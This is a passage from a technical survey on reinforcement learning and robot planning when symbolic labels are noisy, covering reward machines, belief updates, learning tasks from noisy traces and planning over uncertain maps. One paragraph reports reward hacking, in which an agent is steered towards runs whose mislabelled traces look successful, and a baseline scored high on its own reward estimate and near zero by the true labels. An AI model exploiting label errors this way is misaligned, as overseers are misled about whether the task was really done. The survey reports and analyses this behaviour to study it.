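| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside | enters and does the chores |
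| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home, crossing an intersection on the way. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it enters the intersection in reverse. The light is red less than half the time, so after a reverse crossing Naive always guesses that no violation occurred. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the work, gives the long-run chance of red as 0.36. If the colours were independent, two unseen crossings would involve at least one red light 59% of the time, but Naive would still record no violations because it rounds the risk of each crossing down to zero.

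Kitchen shows the opposite fault. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which ones until it enters the kitchen. While the robot wanders around the foyer, IBU treats every step as a new 1/3 chance that the dishes are clean, so after t steps the probability it gives that they have been clean at some point is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps this is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three together, so the robot never enters the kitchen. The correct probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, or about 0.04.

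Naive does well in Kitchen only because each chore starts out done with probability 1/3, which is below Naive's threshold. It therefore treats every chore as not done, and the robot goes to look. If the probability had been 2/3, Naive would have treated every chore as done and left the robot with nothing to do.

These failures occurred even though the training rewards came from the true labels and wrong beliefs brought the agents no extra reward. The cause is probably that a wrong belief hides the difference between situations that should be rewarded differently. After the robot has spent long enough in the foyer, IBU's belief is almost the same as if the robot had done the chores. In Gold Mining, the agent estimated future reward by averaging over machine states, weighted by its belief, so digging repeatedly at the same cell raised the estimate whether or not there was any gold.

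In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal. The colours come from a set of 18 and change in every episode. All three methods learned effective policies, but only TDM tracked the machine accurately when Li and colleagues tested the beliefs on runs of a random policy. The models were least certain when the car was near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar, and a trained agent could remove the doubt by driving closer. A labeller's accuracy on random runs may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a trained agent's runs. Here the agent's choices made labelling easier, whereas the mining robot using IBU sought out the errors.

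Two details of the experiments favour TDM. In Gold Mining, Li and colleagues implemented it as IBU with a handwritten exception for repeated digs, rather than training a network. This test therefore shows that knowing about the dependence helps, but not that a network can learn it. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the abstraction models on new data while the policy was learning, so the models had practically unlimited data from the situations the policy reached. A deployed system would rarely have that many true labels.

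Even with the exception, the mining robot's belief is only as accurate as the probabilities it assigns to the cells. Digging once at each of the two pyrite cells would raise the belief to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 without producing any gold.

The 2022 version varied the size of these errors by scaling the robot's probabilities from fully correct to badly wrong. Naive, there called thresholding, worked well with small errors but failed as soon as the probability for any cell crossed 0.5 in the wrong direction. IBU did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one place. The method that ignored repeated digs was much more robust, which suggests that the false assumption of independence did more damage than the uncertainty about individual cells.

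### What the results guarantee

None of this work derives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The theorems describe optimal behaviour and ideal abstraction models, but do not bound the errors of a trained one. In the workshop version, Li and colleagues prove that an early form of TDM yields an optimal policy, but only if every possible run has some chance of occurring during training, the networks are large enough, and both the belief model and the policy reach the best possible solution to their training problems. Nobody can check the last condition for a real neural network.

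The experiments report average returns, which are hard to convert into a satisfaction probability. In the workshop version of Traffic Light, the agent earns 1 for the package and another 1 for getting home, or −1 for getting home after running a red light. An average of 1.8 could mean that the agent violates the safety requirement by running a red light in 10% of runs and the rest are perfect. It could also mean that the agent never runs a red light, but in 20% of runs it collects the package and fails to return.

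If the robot really had gold on 95% of the occasions when it reported a 95% belief in "has gold", then delivering only at that level would have a known success rate, and the belief itself could serve as the guarantee. Li and colleagues measured how much probability each method gave to the true machine state, averaged over 100 runs of a random policy, and TDM scored best in every environment. They did not test whether a 95% belief was right 95% of the time, and a good average on random runs does not establish that the belief is right at the particular moments when a trained agent decides to deliver.

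A simpler approach is to run the finished policy repeatedly and use the true labels to count how often it satisfies the specification. If it does so in all of 100 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its satisfaction probability is at least 97%. This method treats the labeller, the belief and the policy as one black box, so correlated label errors within a run don't invalidate the calculation. But the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and someone has to establish what really happened in each run.

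TDM also needs the true machine state at every step of its training histories. If the developers have kept the true proposition labels, they can run those labels through the machine for a new task to get new training targets, but they then have to train a new model. Li and colleagues list this as the main limitation of TDM, and warn that for some tasks the data may contain too few examples of rare transitions to train an accurate model.

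### Training without true rewards

Later work relaxes both requirements. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) does without the true rewards. Its agent first learns a labelling function from a fixed set of labelled runs. For each new task, the agent feeds its predicted labels into the reward machine and trains on the rewards the machine outputs. It tracks the machine's state with the Naive method, which treats every predicted label as correct.

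The agent's average return under the true labels was 1.00 out of 1 for visiting three coloured triangles in order, and 0.94 for visiting six objects under an ordering rule. On a simulated robot, it was 0.61 for lifting a green box, which the robot first had to uncover if it was in a closed drawer. Because the agent learns to satisfy the specification on the labelled trace, training can steer it towards runs where the labelled and true traces differ. One baseline predicted rewards for whole tasks directly instead of labelling propositions. On the simulated robot, it produced a policy with a high return by the baseline's own estimate and almost none by the true labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous propositions could lead to such reward hacking.

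Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, need neither true rewards for training nor labelled machine states. A vision-language model labels the images, and the agent calculates its reward from changes in the total it expects to have earned so far under its belief. The belief update takes the labeller's error rates into account. For each possible move of the machine from u to u′ when the labeller reports r, it computes

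> weight(u, u′, r) = sum of P(σ | u) × P(r | σ), over all true labels σ for which δ(u, σ) = u′.

The first factor is how likely σ is to be the true label when the machine is in state u, and the second is how often the labeller reports r when σ is true. The agent multiplies each weight by its old belief in u, adds up the results for each u′, and rescales them to sum to 1. The first factor can rule out impossible events. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" has no effect while the machine records the drawer as locked.

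The extra structure helped where the labels were poor. The table shows the success rates in a simulated scene with a drawer, a window and two locks, for each way of tracking the machine and for true labels in place of the model's.

| Task | Naive | IBU | Fuller update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and re-engage the locks | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
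| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU was no better than Naive on any of the four tasks, so keeping probabilities did not help by itself. The fuller update did as well as the true labels on three tasks. It did much worse on the fourth, which depends on recognising a closed drawer and window, the conditions the vision-language model labels least reliably. In two other environments, where the labels were accurate, all the methods performed about equally well.

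Parac, Ardon and colleagues still need some runs with true proposition labels to estimate the labeller's true-positive and false-positive rates. Their paper, like the earlier ones, reports success rates but does not derive a bound on the satisfaction probability.

Their update also assumes that the labeller's errors at different steps are independent given the true labels, so the mining robot's problem can return. Suppose a dig yields gold with probability 0.1, and the labeller reports gold for 90% of successful digs and 10% of unsuccessful ones. After one report of gold, the belief in "has gold" is 0.5. If the robot digs again in the same place and gets another report of gold, the update raises the belief to 0.75, then to 0.875 after a third, and to 1 − 0.5^k after k reports. If the labeller always outputs the same label for the same cell, the later reports add no evidence and the belief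 should stay at 0.5.

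## An office delivery robot: learning the task from noisy labels

The delivery, pipeline and mining examples all start from a specification that someone has written down correctly, so label errors affect only whether a run appears to satisfy it. Sometimes nobody has written the task down, and the agent has to infer the reward machine from runs that succeeded or failed. Label errors can then make the specification itself wrong, and the simple lower bound on success needs an extra term:

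> P(run achieves the real task) ≥ P(labelled trace satisfies the learned machine) − P(run contains a label error) − P(learned machine gives the wrong verdict on the true trace).

With the earlier figures of 95% and 3%, the guarantee is still 92% if the machine is correct, but it falls to 82% if the machine gives the wrong verdict on 10% of true traces.

Learning methods that assume perfect labels treat any mismatch as proof that the machine is wrong. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, ISA, which learns a machine while the agent trains. Whenever the machine's state conflicts with what happened in a run, ISA adds the trace to its examples and looks for the smallest machine that fits them all. With correct labels, the process must end, because there are finitely many candidate machines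 and each new example permanently rules out the current one.

A single missed label can make learning fail. If the labeller misses the coffee machine, a successful delivery leaves the same trace as an empty-handed visit to the office. No machine can then classify both runs correctly, so ISA would keep adding states without ever finding one that does. In the ten-cell office of *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, one falsely detected obstacle is enough to leave no machine that fits the rewards. Other errors create no contradiction, and the learner builds them into the machine.

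### What one detection is worth

Prob-IRM, the method that Parac and colleagues developed for this problem, replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability. It describes a sensor by two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the sensor reports a proposition when it is true, and specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the proposition is false. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior, which is how likely the proposition was before the reading:

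> P(coffee | detection) = sensitivity × prior / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)).

In Parac and colleagues' example, two of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so the prior is 2/108. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99. A robot that visited every cell once would make, on average, 1.98 correct coffee detections and 1.06 false ones, so the probability that a coffee detection is correct is only 1.98/3.04, or about 0.65. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the same calculation gives 0.48.

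The prior comes from how often each proposition occurs in the environment, but the correct prior also depends on where the robot goes. If a trained robot spent one step in ten at a coffee machine, the same detection would imply a 0.92 probability that it was at one. Prob-IRM does not update its sensor model during training, so its probabilities can be wrong even when the sensitivity and specificity are correct.

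### Three assumptions

Parac and colleagues assume that the probability of each proposition depends only on the current reading of its own sensor (conditional independence). They also assume that the agent can tell with certainty when a run has ended and whether it achieved the task (known termination), which they consider reasonable when a person supervises the robot. They fix the rewards at 1 for success, −1 for an irreversible failure, such as stepping on a decoration, and 0 otherwise, so only the machine's structure remains to be learned.

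The learner relies mainly on known termination, which supplies the correct verdict on every run. It has to find a machine that reproduces these verdicts from unreliable labels. If it also had to use the same faulty sensors to determine whether a run had succeeded, it would have nothing reliable to check its machine against.

### From noisy traces to a machine

Prob-IRM starts with a machine that never leaves its initial state. Each run produces a noisy trace, which gives a probability for every proposition at every step. Prob-IRM samples ten concrete traces from each noisy trace, using these probabilities to decide independently whether each proposition is true at each step. It then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats from the sampled traces.

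Take a successful delivery in which the coffee and office sensors each fired once, at the right moment, with the probabilities 0.65 and 0.48 from above. Leaving aside the tiny probabilities at other steps, the samples would be:

| Sampled trace | Probability |
|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0.31 |
| coffee | 0.34 |
| office | 0.17 |
| empty | 0.18 |

All four count as successes, although only "coffee, office" describes the task correctly. The learner can still find the right machine if the other three appear often enough among unfinished runs.

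The learner is ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, which means that it searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Each distinct sampled trace becomes one example, with a penalty that grows with the number of times it occurred. Prob-IRM also weights the examples so that successes, failures and unfinished runs count about equally. ILASP then looks for the machine with the lowest score:

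> score = length of the machine's rules + total penalty of the examples it gets wrong.

If a false detection produces a trace only once, that trace has a small penalty, so explaining it isn't worth an extra transition. But the learner can't distinguish such a trace from one produced by a rare, genuine event. With the default settings, the penalties add up to 3,200 and Prob-IRM discards any example with a penalty below 2. If each of the three classes accounts for a third of the total, a particular failing trace must make up roughly one in 500 of the failure examples to influence the machine, which is worrying if the rare failures matter most.

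With noisy labels, one mismatch no longer proves that the machine is wrong. Prob-IRM instead keeps a belief over the machine's states. The error for a run is minus the logarithm of the probability that this belief gave to the actual outcome at the end of the run. When the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55% for the right outcome, ILASP learns a new machine. Prob-IRM adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one, and after a switch the agent has to learn a new policy from scratch.

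A trained agent tends to repeat one good route, so its recent traces contain few failures or alternative routes. To keep what it learned from earlier runs, Prob-IRM generates additional examples from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the normal weight.

The agent's rewards also come from its belief. At each step it receives the increase in its belief that the task is complete, minus the increase in its belief that the task has failed. Reward shaping adds a bonus when the belief moves towards states fewer transitions from completion. The agent uses the same independent belief update that misled the mining robot, though Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this problem in their experiments.

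### How noisy the sensors were

The main experiments use "sensor confidences" of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A confidence is the probability that a detection is correct, not the sensor's accuracy. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, an earlier version of the work, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose each sensor's sensitivity and specificity to produce a given confidence. With the prior of 2/108, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995, so the sensor is wrong at about one step in 213. The 0.99 sensor in the worked example is wrong more often.

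These small error rates still matter in long runs. Over 500 steps, the limit for the coffee task, a sensor with a confidence of 0.8 would give more than two false reports of coffee on average.

### Six tasks and three baselines

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks on the office grid, using five sets of ten random maps. They also tested three tasks in WaterWorld, a continuous environment in which the agent is a ball that must touch moving balls of given colours. In most experiments, only the sensor for the first proposition the task required was noisy.

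One baseline had a correct, handcrafted reward machine and tracked its state with the same kind of belief. Another, ISA, treated the noisy labels as correct. The third, recurrent PPO, used a neural network with memory instead of a reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | matches the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | never succeeds consistently |
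| Coffee and mail, then office | comparable to the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | fails |
| Touch red, green, blue in order | close to the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | learns much more slowly |
| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine | gets worse with noise | succeeds, but more slowly |
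| Touch red, green, blue, cyan in order | succeeds at every noise level | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

ISA failed on the last task because Parac and colleagues' training set-up gave it all the conflicting examples at once and ILASP ran out of time. Noise had little to do with this failure. The other tasks are more informative about noise, because ISA usually worked on them with perfect labels and got much worse when a single sensor became noisy.

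Reward shaping made Prob-IRM train faster on the coffee task but changed its final performance only slightly. Without the equal weighting of classes, the first machines captured only the rule about avoiding decorations, since a randomly moving robot fails far more often than it succeeds. The relearning threshold made little difference. A total penalty of only 100 or 200 led to machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably.

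Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. With these labels, neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached its best performance on the coffee task, though Prob-IRM was only slightly worse. Most of the loss here came from the labels, and knowing the correct specification didn't remove it.

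### Where the method breaks down

Longer tasks are harder to learn. With a confidence of 0.8, agents did well when they had to visit up to three locations in order, got worse at four and did very badly at five. If each required detection has an 80% chance of surviving the sampling, a complete sequence survives 51% of the time for three locations and 33% for five. More noise also slows ILASP's search. For the four-location task at 0.8, ILASP took 27% of the training time on average and 75% in the worst case. In the 2024 experiments with noise on all the relevant sensors, Parać and colleagues found that the lowest practical confidence was about 0.75. At 0.5, training did not finish within 24 hours.

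Prob-IRM also loses ISA's guarantee of convergence. Parac and colleagues show why with a task where the robot must visit either A or B. They set the total penalty to 10 and add 6 to a machine's score for each transition, with lower scores preferred. The correct machine needs two transitions and scores 12. A machine that accepts only the more common destination scores 6 plus the penalty for the other, which is at most 5. Prob-IRM therefore never selects the correct machine, however many runs the agent collects, and may switch between the two wrong ones forever. The case is contrived, with a much smaller penalty total than the default, and each switch needs exponentially more runs than the last. But it shows that collecting more data cannot always correct the specification, even when every label is right.

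### A good policy from a wrong machine

The experiments support the claim that when the sensors' error rates are known and low, an agent can often learn a task about as well, on average, as one given the correct machine. They do not bound the probability that the learned machine is wrong, which is the last term in the inequality above.

High returns are weak evidence about that term. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, agents with the learned machine did better than those with the handcrafted one. The learned machine slowed the build-up of belief, described earlier, that can end an episode too early. So the best machine for training may be partly adapted to the sensors. An engineer who reuses it as a specification, perhaps with better sensors, could be checking the wrong requirement.

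Counting the finished policy's successes, as one could for the mining robot, would give a lower bound on that policy's probability of success. It would not show that the machine gives correct verdicts on other traces, and a trained policy produces few such traces. Testing the machine would require comparing its verdicts with the real outcomes on fresh, varied runs with true labels.

Even that test can miss an error if the environment never produces a trace that reveals it. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Prob-IRM would learn a machine that requires only "office", because it is the simplest one that fits every possible run. If someone later opened a second door, the robot could enter without coffee, and the machine would record a successful delivery.

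## A robot with an uncertain map: planning over beliefs about labels

Even a correct specification is hard to satisfy if the robot doesn't know where on its map the propositions hold. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) study a drone that has to visit region 1 and then region 2. The drone always knows which grid cell it is in, and its moves always succeed. For each cell, it has only a probability that the cell belongs to region 1, region 2 or neither. The regions don't move during the mission.

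### Uncertain labels in the product model

The planner builds a product model from the grid and the task's automaton, whose states here are "neither visited", "region 1 visited" and "done". Tasks with a hazard also have a "trash" state, like "failed" in the coffee delivery. Because the next cell's label is uncertain, Taheri and Aksaray give each possible next automaton state a probability:

> P(automaton goes from s to s′ when the robot enters cell x) = sum of p(x, l), over all labels l that take s to s′.

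Here p(x, l) is the robot's current belief that cell x has label l. Suppose a cell belongs to region 1 with probability 0.3, to region 2 with probability 0.1 and to neither with probability 0.6. If the robot has visited neither region, entering this cell has a 0.3 chance of making progress. Once the robot has visited region 1, entering the cell has a 0.1 chance of completing the task.

The robot receives a penalty of β for each move until it finishes, and a penalty of β/(1 − γ) if it enters the trash state. The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later penalties count slightly less. The trash-state penalty equals the total discounted penalty for moving forever without finishing. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is −100 for a run that violates the specification or never finishes, and about −9.6 for a run that finishes in ten moves. A policy's expected return is therefore above −100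 exactly when it has some chance of success.

A planner that maximises this return may choose a route with a lower satisfaction probability. For example, a ten-move route with a 5% chance of entering a hazard scores about −14, while a safe twenty-move route scores about −18, so the planner chooses the riskier route.

The robot's sensor keeps it out of the hazard. The robot reads the labels of its own cell and of every cell within sensor range, which is at least one move, and sets its beliefs about them to 0 or 1. Whenever a reading differs from the earlier belief, the planner reruns value iteration with the new probabilities. On the risky route, the robot would see the hazard from the cell before it and plan a way around.

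### Certain success with a perfect sensor

Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot always completes its task if its sensor readings are correct and if, at every point in the mission, there is a policy with some chance of success from every state except trash. The second condition rules out dead ends, such as a one-way door that the robot has to go through before it can find out what is behind it.

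The proof has two cases. If the best policy leads only through cells with known labels, then only one run is possible, and it must succeed because the policy has some chance of success. Otherwise, the robot will eventually learn another cell's label, which can happen at most once per cell.

So the robot is guaranteed to succeed even if the initial probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they leave some way of succeeding. Poor estimates only make the route longer. But the guarantee requires a perfect sensor. If the sensor misreads each of N cells with probability at most e, and always gives the same answer for the same cell, the T × e bound applies with cells in place of steps, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 1 − N × e. For a map of 36 cells, this is 0.96 if e is 0.001 and 0.64 if e is 0.01.

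In the main simulation, the robot had to visit a pick-up point and then a delivery point on each of 500 random maps of 36 cells, all generated from the same initial belief. Taheri and Aksaray compared their planner with Guo and Zavlanos's 2018 planner, which computes the whole plan before the mission starts.

| Planner | Maps completed | Mean moves | Median moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and Aksaray | 500 | 9.75 | 9.0 |
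| Guo and Zavlanos, as published | 139 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Guo and Zavlanos, with belief updates and replanning | 500 | 10.67 | 8.5 |

The theorem predicts the 500 successes, since the simulated sensor was perfect and Taheri and Aksaray adjusted any map that lacked a pick-up or delivery point, so the successes are little evidence of robustness. Once the older planner could replan, it also completed every map, with a higher mean but a slightly lower median than the new method. The new method had a clearer advantage in speed. On a map of 400 cells with every label uncertain, it computed a policy in 0.83 seconds, while the older one took 44.4 seconds.

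Taheri and Aksaray also flew a small quadrotor, using AprilTags as the labels. These are printed markers that a camera can identify accurately, so the flights did not test what happens when the robot misreads a cell.

### Labels that change and labels that stay put

The older planner got stuck because it models an uncertain label as one that appears and disappears. When the robot reaches a possible delivery point and finds nothing there, it waits for the label to appear, even if it never will.

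For some tasks this kind of model is right. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, had in mind roads that may be congested and parking spaces that may be taken. They assume that each proposition holds at each location with a known probability, independently of the others and of what happened on earlier visits. The robot learns the label when it arrives. Ding and colleagues make the label part of the state, so that (v, Z) means "at location v, observing the set of propositions Z". The transition probabilities are

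> P((v, Z) to (v′, Z′) under action u) = P(v to v′ under u) × P(observing exactly Z′ at v′),

where the last factor multiplies together the probability of each proposition in Z′ and one minus the probability of each proposition outside it. They prove that the best policy for this ordinary MDP is also the best for the original problem. Standard model checking then gives the highest achievable satisfaction probability for any LTL formula.

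In an example from Ding and colleagues, a robot on patrol has a 0.8 chance of observing a certain event each time it enters a room. After three visits, the probability that it has observed the event at least once is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. Ding and colleagues do not distinguish the observed label from the true one, so a false detection would count as a success.

If the 0.8 is instead the probability that a fixed object is in the room, it is still 0.8 after three visits, as with the mining robot's repeated digs. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives an example in which a product model would allow the same cell to have a property on one visit and lack it on the next, which could not happen in the world.

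Taheri and Aksaray's product model also draws a cell's label anew each time the robot enters, so a plan to keep re-entering a cell until it turns out to be region 1 looks certain to work. The robot is not misled, because it reads the real label before it gets there. But the error remains in the planner's expected return, which is another reason not to treat that return as a measure of the satisfaction probability.

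### Joint beliefs and thresholds

A planner that respects fixed labels has to consider whole maps. Write b(m) for the robot's belief that m is the true map, where a map assigns a label to every cell. The probability that a policy succeeds is then

> P(success) = sum over all maps m of b(m) × P(the run satisfies the formula, given that m is the true map).

This is the quantity we want, but finding it directly takes a lot of computation. With two propositions and 36 cells, there are 2^72 possible maps, or about 5 × 10^21.

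Many planners avoid the sum by putting the uncertainty inside the propositions:

> "in region A" counts as true when P(the robot is in region A) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the planner treats "in region A" as true whenever it is at least 95% likely, then looks for a path that satisfies the formula as if these labels were certain. Another reason for using thresholds is that a user can set a stricter one for avoiding a hostile agent than for reaching a goal (Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, 2020).

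The threshold for each proposition doesn't carry over to the formula, as three small examples with δ = 0.05 show.

| Task | What the robot believes | Threshold planner | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit ten regions | 0.95 chance of being in the right place at each stop | accepts the plan | between 0.5 and 0.95 |
| Visit region A | A is exactly one of five cells, each with probability 0.2 | finds no plan | 1, if the robot visits all five |
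| Always not "in region D" | 0.9 chance that one cell on the route is in D | accepts the plan | 0.1 |

For the ten regions, the chances of failure add up to at most 0.5, so the guarantee is only 0.5. The true probability is 0.5 if the errors never coincide, in which case the robot misses exactly one region in half of the possible maps. It is 0.95^10, or about 0.6, if the errors are independent, and 0.95 if they all have the same cause, such as a map shifted to one side. To guarantee 0.95 without knowing how the errors are related, the designer must raise each region's threshold to 0.995.

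With the five cells, the threshold planner is too cautious. It misses a plan that is certain to work because no single cell reaches 0.95. Taheri and Aksaray criticise thresholds for this reason, and also because the planner treats all cells above the threshold as equally good.

As the last example shows, "not (in D with probability at least 0.95)" means only that the probability of being in D is below 0.95, so a cell with a 0.9 chance of being in D is allowed. Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2022), in *Planning with SiMBA*, point out this problem and add a separate proposition for each region, such as "outside D with probability at least 0.95". A specification that uses this proposition would reject the route. The new proposition is not the negation of the original, since both are false when the robot has a 0.5 chance of being in D. Anyone writing a specification therefore has to decide whether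 each "not" negates the original proposition or asserts the new one.

Kantaros and colleagues deal with negation by giving each proposition its own threshold. In one of their examples, a drone must bring supplies to a person without coming too close to a pole. If the threshold for "near a pole" is 0.05, "not near a pole" means that the risk of being near one is below 5%. But their formula uses only the most likely landmark of each class. With three possible poles, each carrying a 4% risk, the drone would count as safe even though its total risk could be 12%. The threshold also applies separately at each moment, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher still.

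### One confidence region for the whole map

*Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps* (Fu, Atanasov and colleagues, 2015) keeps the planning problem simple and still gives one probability for the whole formula. The robot uses a semantic map, which records objects such as tables and doors along with their estimated positions. The positions follow a joint normal distribution, and Fu and colleagues assume that the robot knows what each object is.

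The planner uses a confidence region, a set of possible maps that contains the true one with probability δ, where δ is the confidence and not the permitted risk. At each point on a path, the planner keeps a label only if it is the same in every map in the region, and otherwise uses the empty label. If the true map is in the region, every label the planner keeps is correct, so the resulting trace is the true trace with some labels missing.

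Missing labels cannot make a robot appear to have visited a destination it skipped, as with the lossy channels in the discussion of runtime monitors. For tasks of reaching places, possibly in a given order, a path that satisfies the formula on the reduced trace therefore satisfies it in the real world with probability at least δ, regardless of the number of propositions. For "always safe", a missing label could hide a hazard, so the planner rejects any move that would be unsafe on at least one map in the region.

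The drawback is that the robot needs larger margins. Suppose there are ten landmarks, with independent position errors of standard deviation σ in each of two directions. A 95% region for one landmark is a disc of radius 2.4σ. The usual 95% ellipsoid for all ten allows any one landmark to be up to 5.6σ from its estimated position, so the robot has to come close enough to avoid a miss anywhere in that range. Ten separate 99.5% discs also contain all ten landmarks with probability at least 0.95, and their radius is only 3.3σ. A designer can therefore reduce the margins by applying the same theorem with these discs instead of the ellipsoid.

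In either case, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the map distribution. If the mapping software underestimates its errors, the true map will lie outside the region more often than δ allows.

### Looking before acting

A robot that is too uncertain to act can gather more information. Kantaros and colleagues plan for this when the uncertainty is about landmark positions. They assume that position readings depend linearly on the true positions, with normally distributed noise of known size. A Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements) can then predict how uncertain the robot will be after a series of readings without knowing their values. This lets the planner choose a detour because it will raise a proposition's probability above its threshold.

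This doesn't work for the classes of objects, because nobody can predict what a classifier will output for an image the robot has not yet taken. The planner therefore holds the class probabilities fixed and replans if later images change them enough. Kantaros and colleagues prove that with enough random samples their planner will find a plan if one exists, and that its plans approach optimality. Both results apply to the formula with thresholds in it, and neither bounds the probability that the robot completes the original task.

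In *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2019) also have the planner add sensing actions when the robot's confidence is too low for the specification.

Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020), in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, return to fixed but unknown labels and combine sensing with a calculation of the joint probability. Their robot has a belief about every proposition in every cell, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading. According to the account in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, the robot then goes through the following steps:

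1. If the belief has changed only slightly, it continues with its current policy.
2. Otherwise it takes the most probable map, in which a proposition holds wherever its probability is at least 0.5, and computes the best policy for that map.
3. It calculates the exact probability that this policy will complete the task, given its belief about the labels.
4. If the risk of failure is below a chosen limit, it acts. If not, it looks for a way to reduce its uncertainty.

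Using the most probable map makes planning fast, and the risk calculation guards against relying on it too much, but the resulting policy may not be the best one for the full belief. In the example with five cells, each cell has a probability below 0.5 of belonging to region A, so the most probable map does not contain region A. Planning on that map cannot produce a route that visits all five cells, so the robot has to resolve the uncertainty by sensing.

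The probability in step 3 is exact relative to the belief, but it is the real chance of success only if the robot's initial probabilities and the sensor's error rates are correct. The update also assumes that the propositions in a cell are independent, although *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* notes that a known joint distribution could replace this assumption.

### What repeated readings can establish

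In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis and colleagues apply this way of updating beliefs to a robot that must also learn its task. The robot infers a reward machine using the most probable labels. When its beliefs about the labels have changed enough, it discards the machine, the policy and the stored examples, and starts again.

They prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if two conditions hold. After some finite number of episodes, the most probable label must be correct in every cell and stay correct. Each episode must also last at least 2^(n+1) × (k + 1) − 1 steps, where n is the number of cells and k is the number of states in the true reward machine. For their ten-cell office and a machine with four states, that is 10,239 steps. For the 108-cell office in the previous section it would be about 3 × 10^33, so the theorem says nothing about any run that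 a real robot could make there. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments the robot learned its task even with randomly chosen sensor models.)

Whether the labels become correct depends on the sensor. Write t for its sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. After D detections and B blank readings of the same cell,

> odds that the proposition holds = initial odds × (t / f)^D × ((1 − t) / (1 − f))^B.

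If t and f are equal, the readings carry no information and the odds never change. If they differ even slightly, the robot should learn the truth after enough readings. Verginis and colleagues used a more complicated formula and found this difficult to prove, so they supported it with plots for 500 random sensor settings in each of four cases. With odds, the result follows from the law of large numbers, as long as the readings are independent and the robot knows t and f.

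Suppose t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Each detection multiplies the odds by 9 and each blank divides them by 9. Ten looks at a cell that contains coffee will typically give nine detections and one blank, which together multiply the odds by 9^8, or about 43 million.

Suppose that glare makes the sensor report coffee on 60% of its looks at one empty cell, while the robot still assumes 10%. After 50 looks, with 30 detections and 20 blanks, the robot's odds that the cell contains coffee have risen by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. The robot is now practically certain of a wrong label, and more looks will tend to make it more certain. The risk calculation of Ghasemi and colleagues would give almost no risk from this cell, because it takes the robot's belief as given.

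## An aircraft on a taxiway: from a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

A vehicle's controller acts on the labeller's output at every step, so label errors change where the vehicle goes as well as what its log records. If engineers have measured how often the labeller makes each kind of error, they can include those frequencies in a Markov chain model of the whole vehicle. A model checker can then compute the probability that the errors cause a failure.

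### A car that should stop only for pedestrians

Badithela and colleagues work this out for a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this doesn't change during the run. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell.

At each step the classifier reports one of the three classes, and the controller takes the report as true. If the report is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan that provably stops the car in cell 56. If it is "other object", the car slows to one cell per step, and if it is "nothing", the car accelerates towards its maximum speed. The speed can change by at most one cell per step at a time. The main confusion matrix in the example is:

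| Reported class | Truly a pedestrian | Truly another object | Truly nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
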